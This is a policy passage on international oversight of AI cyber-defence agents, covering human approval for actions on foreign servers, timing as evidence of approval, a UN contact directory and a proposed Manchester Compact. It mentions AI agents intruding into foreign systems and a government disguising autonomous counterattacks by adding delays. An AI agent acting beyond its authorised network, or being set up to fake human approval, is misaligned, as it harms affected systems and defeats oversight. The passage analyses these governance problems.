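The Shanghai and Virginia example suggests letting a defensive agent block traffic, disconnect machines and restore backups on its own network, but requiring a person to approve anything it does to a computer abroad. As the discussion of Japan's law showed, this limit hinders defenders rather little and fits the rules on countermeasures and necessity.

An outsider could partly check from timing whether a person approved a counterattack. If it arrives half a second after a probe, no person approved it. A government could cheat by programming its agent to wait twenty minutes, but even that would be slightly safer because somebody would have time to notice a mistake. Published national rules would also help. Chinese officials can read in Japan's law who must approve an operation on a foreign server. They can learn much less from the American scheme that lets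 vetted companies disrupt criminals abroad.

### The UN mechanism and the Manchester Compact

Agents from countries other than China and the United States will also cause incidents. The UN's permanent mechanism on cyber security, which succeeded the working group in 2026, is open to every member state. Its most practical part is a directory of contact points that more than 100 governments have joined. If an agent from France got into a waterworks in Kenya, officials could use the directory to find the right person to contact. The UN tests the directory by sending messages that each contact has to answer, so participants can see which governments respond.

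The mechanism has achieved little on AI so far, and its first year appears to have produced no rule on AI agents. It decides by consensus, so one unwilling government can block anything stricter. It has no inspectors and cannot demand a company's logs, so states could check compliance with any new norm only by accusing one another, as they do now.

Britain wants to try a smaller group. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced plans for a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says the compact should cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China but not Iran or most of the small states that would struggle to identify whose agent had entered their systems.

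Independent checks would set the compact apart from the other proposals. An outside group that can read a developer's transcripts, as METR did after the Hugging Face intrusion, could judge whether the company had reported its accidents honestly. It could not do that for an intelligence service, and no large power is likely to let it try. American support is also doubtful. At Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump might accept a voluntary compact, but a government that stopped disclosing its incidents would then lose only some goodwill.

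Britain could make the disclosure part more convincing by disclosing its own incident first. AISI could tell the governments concerned where the people its agents targeted in July 2026 were located, and publish a list of those countries.
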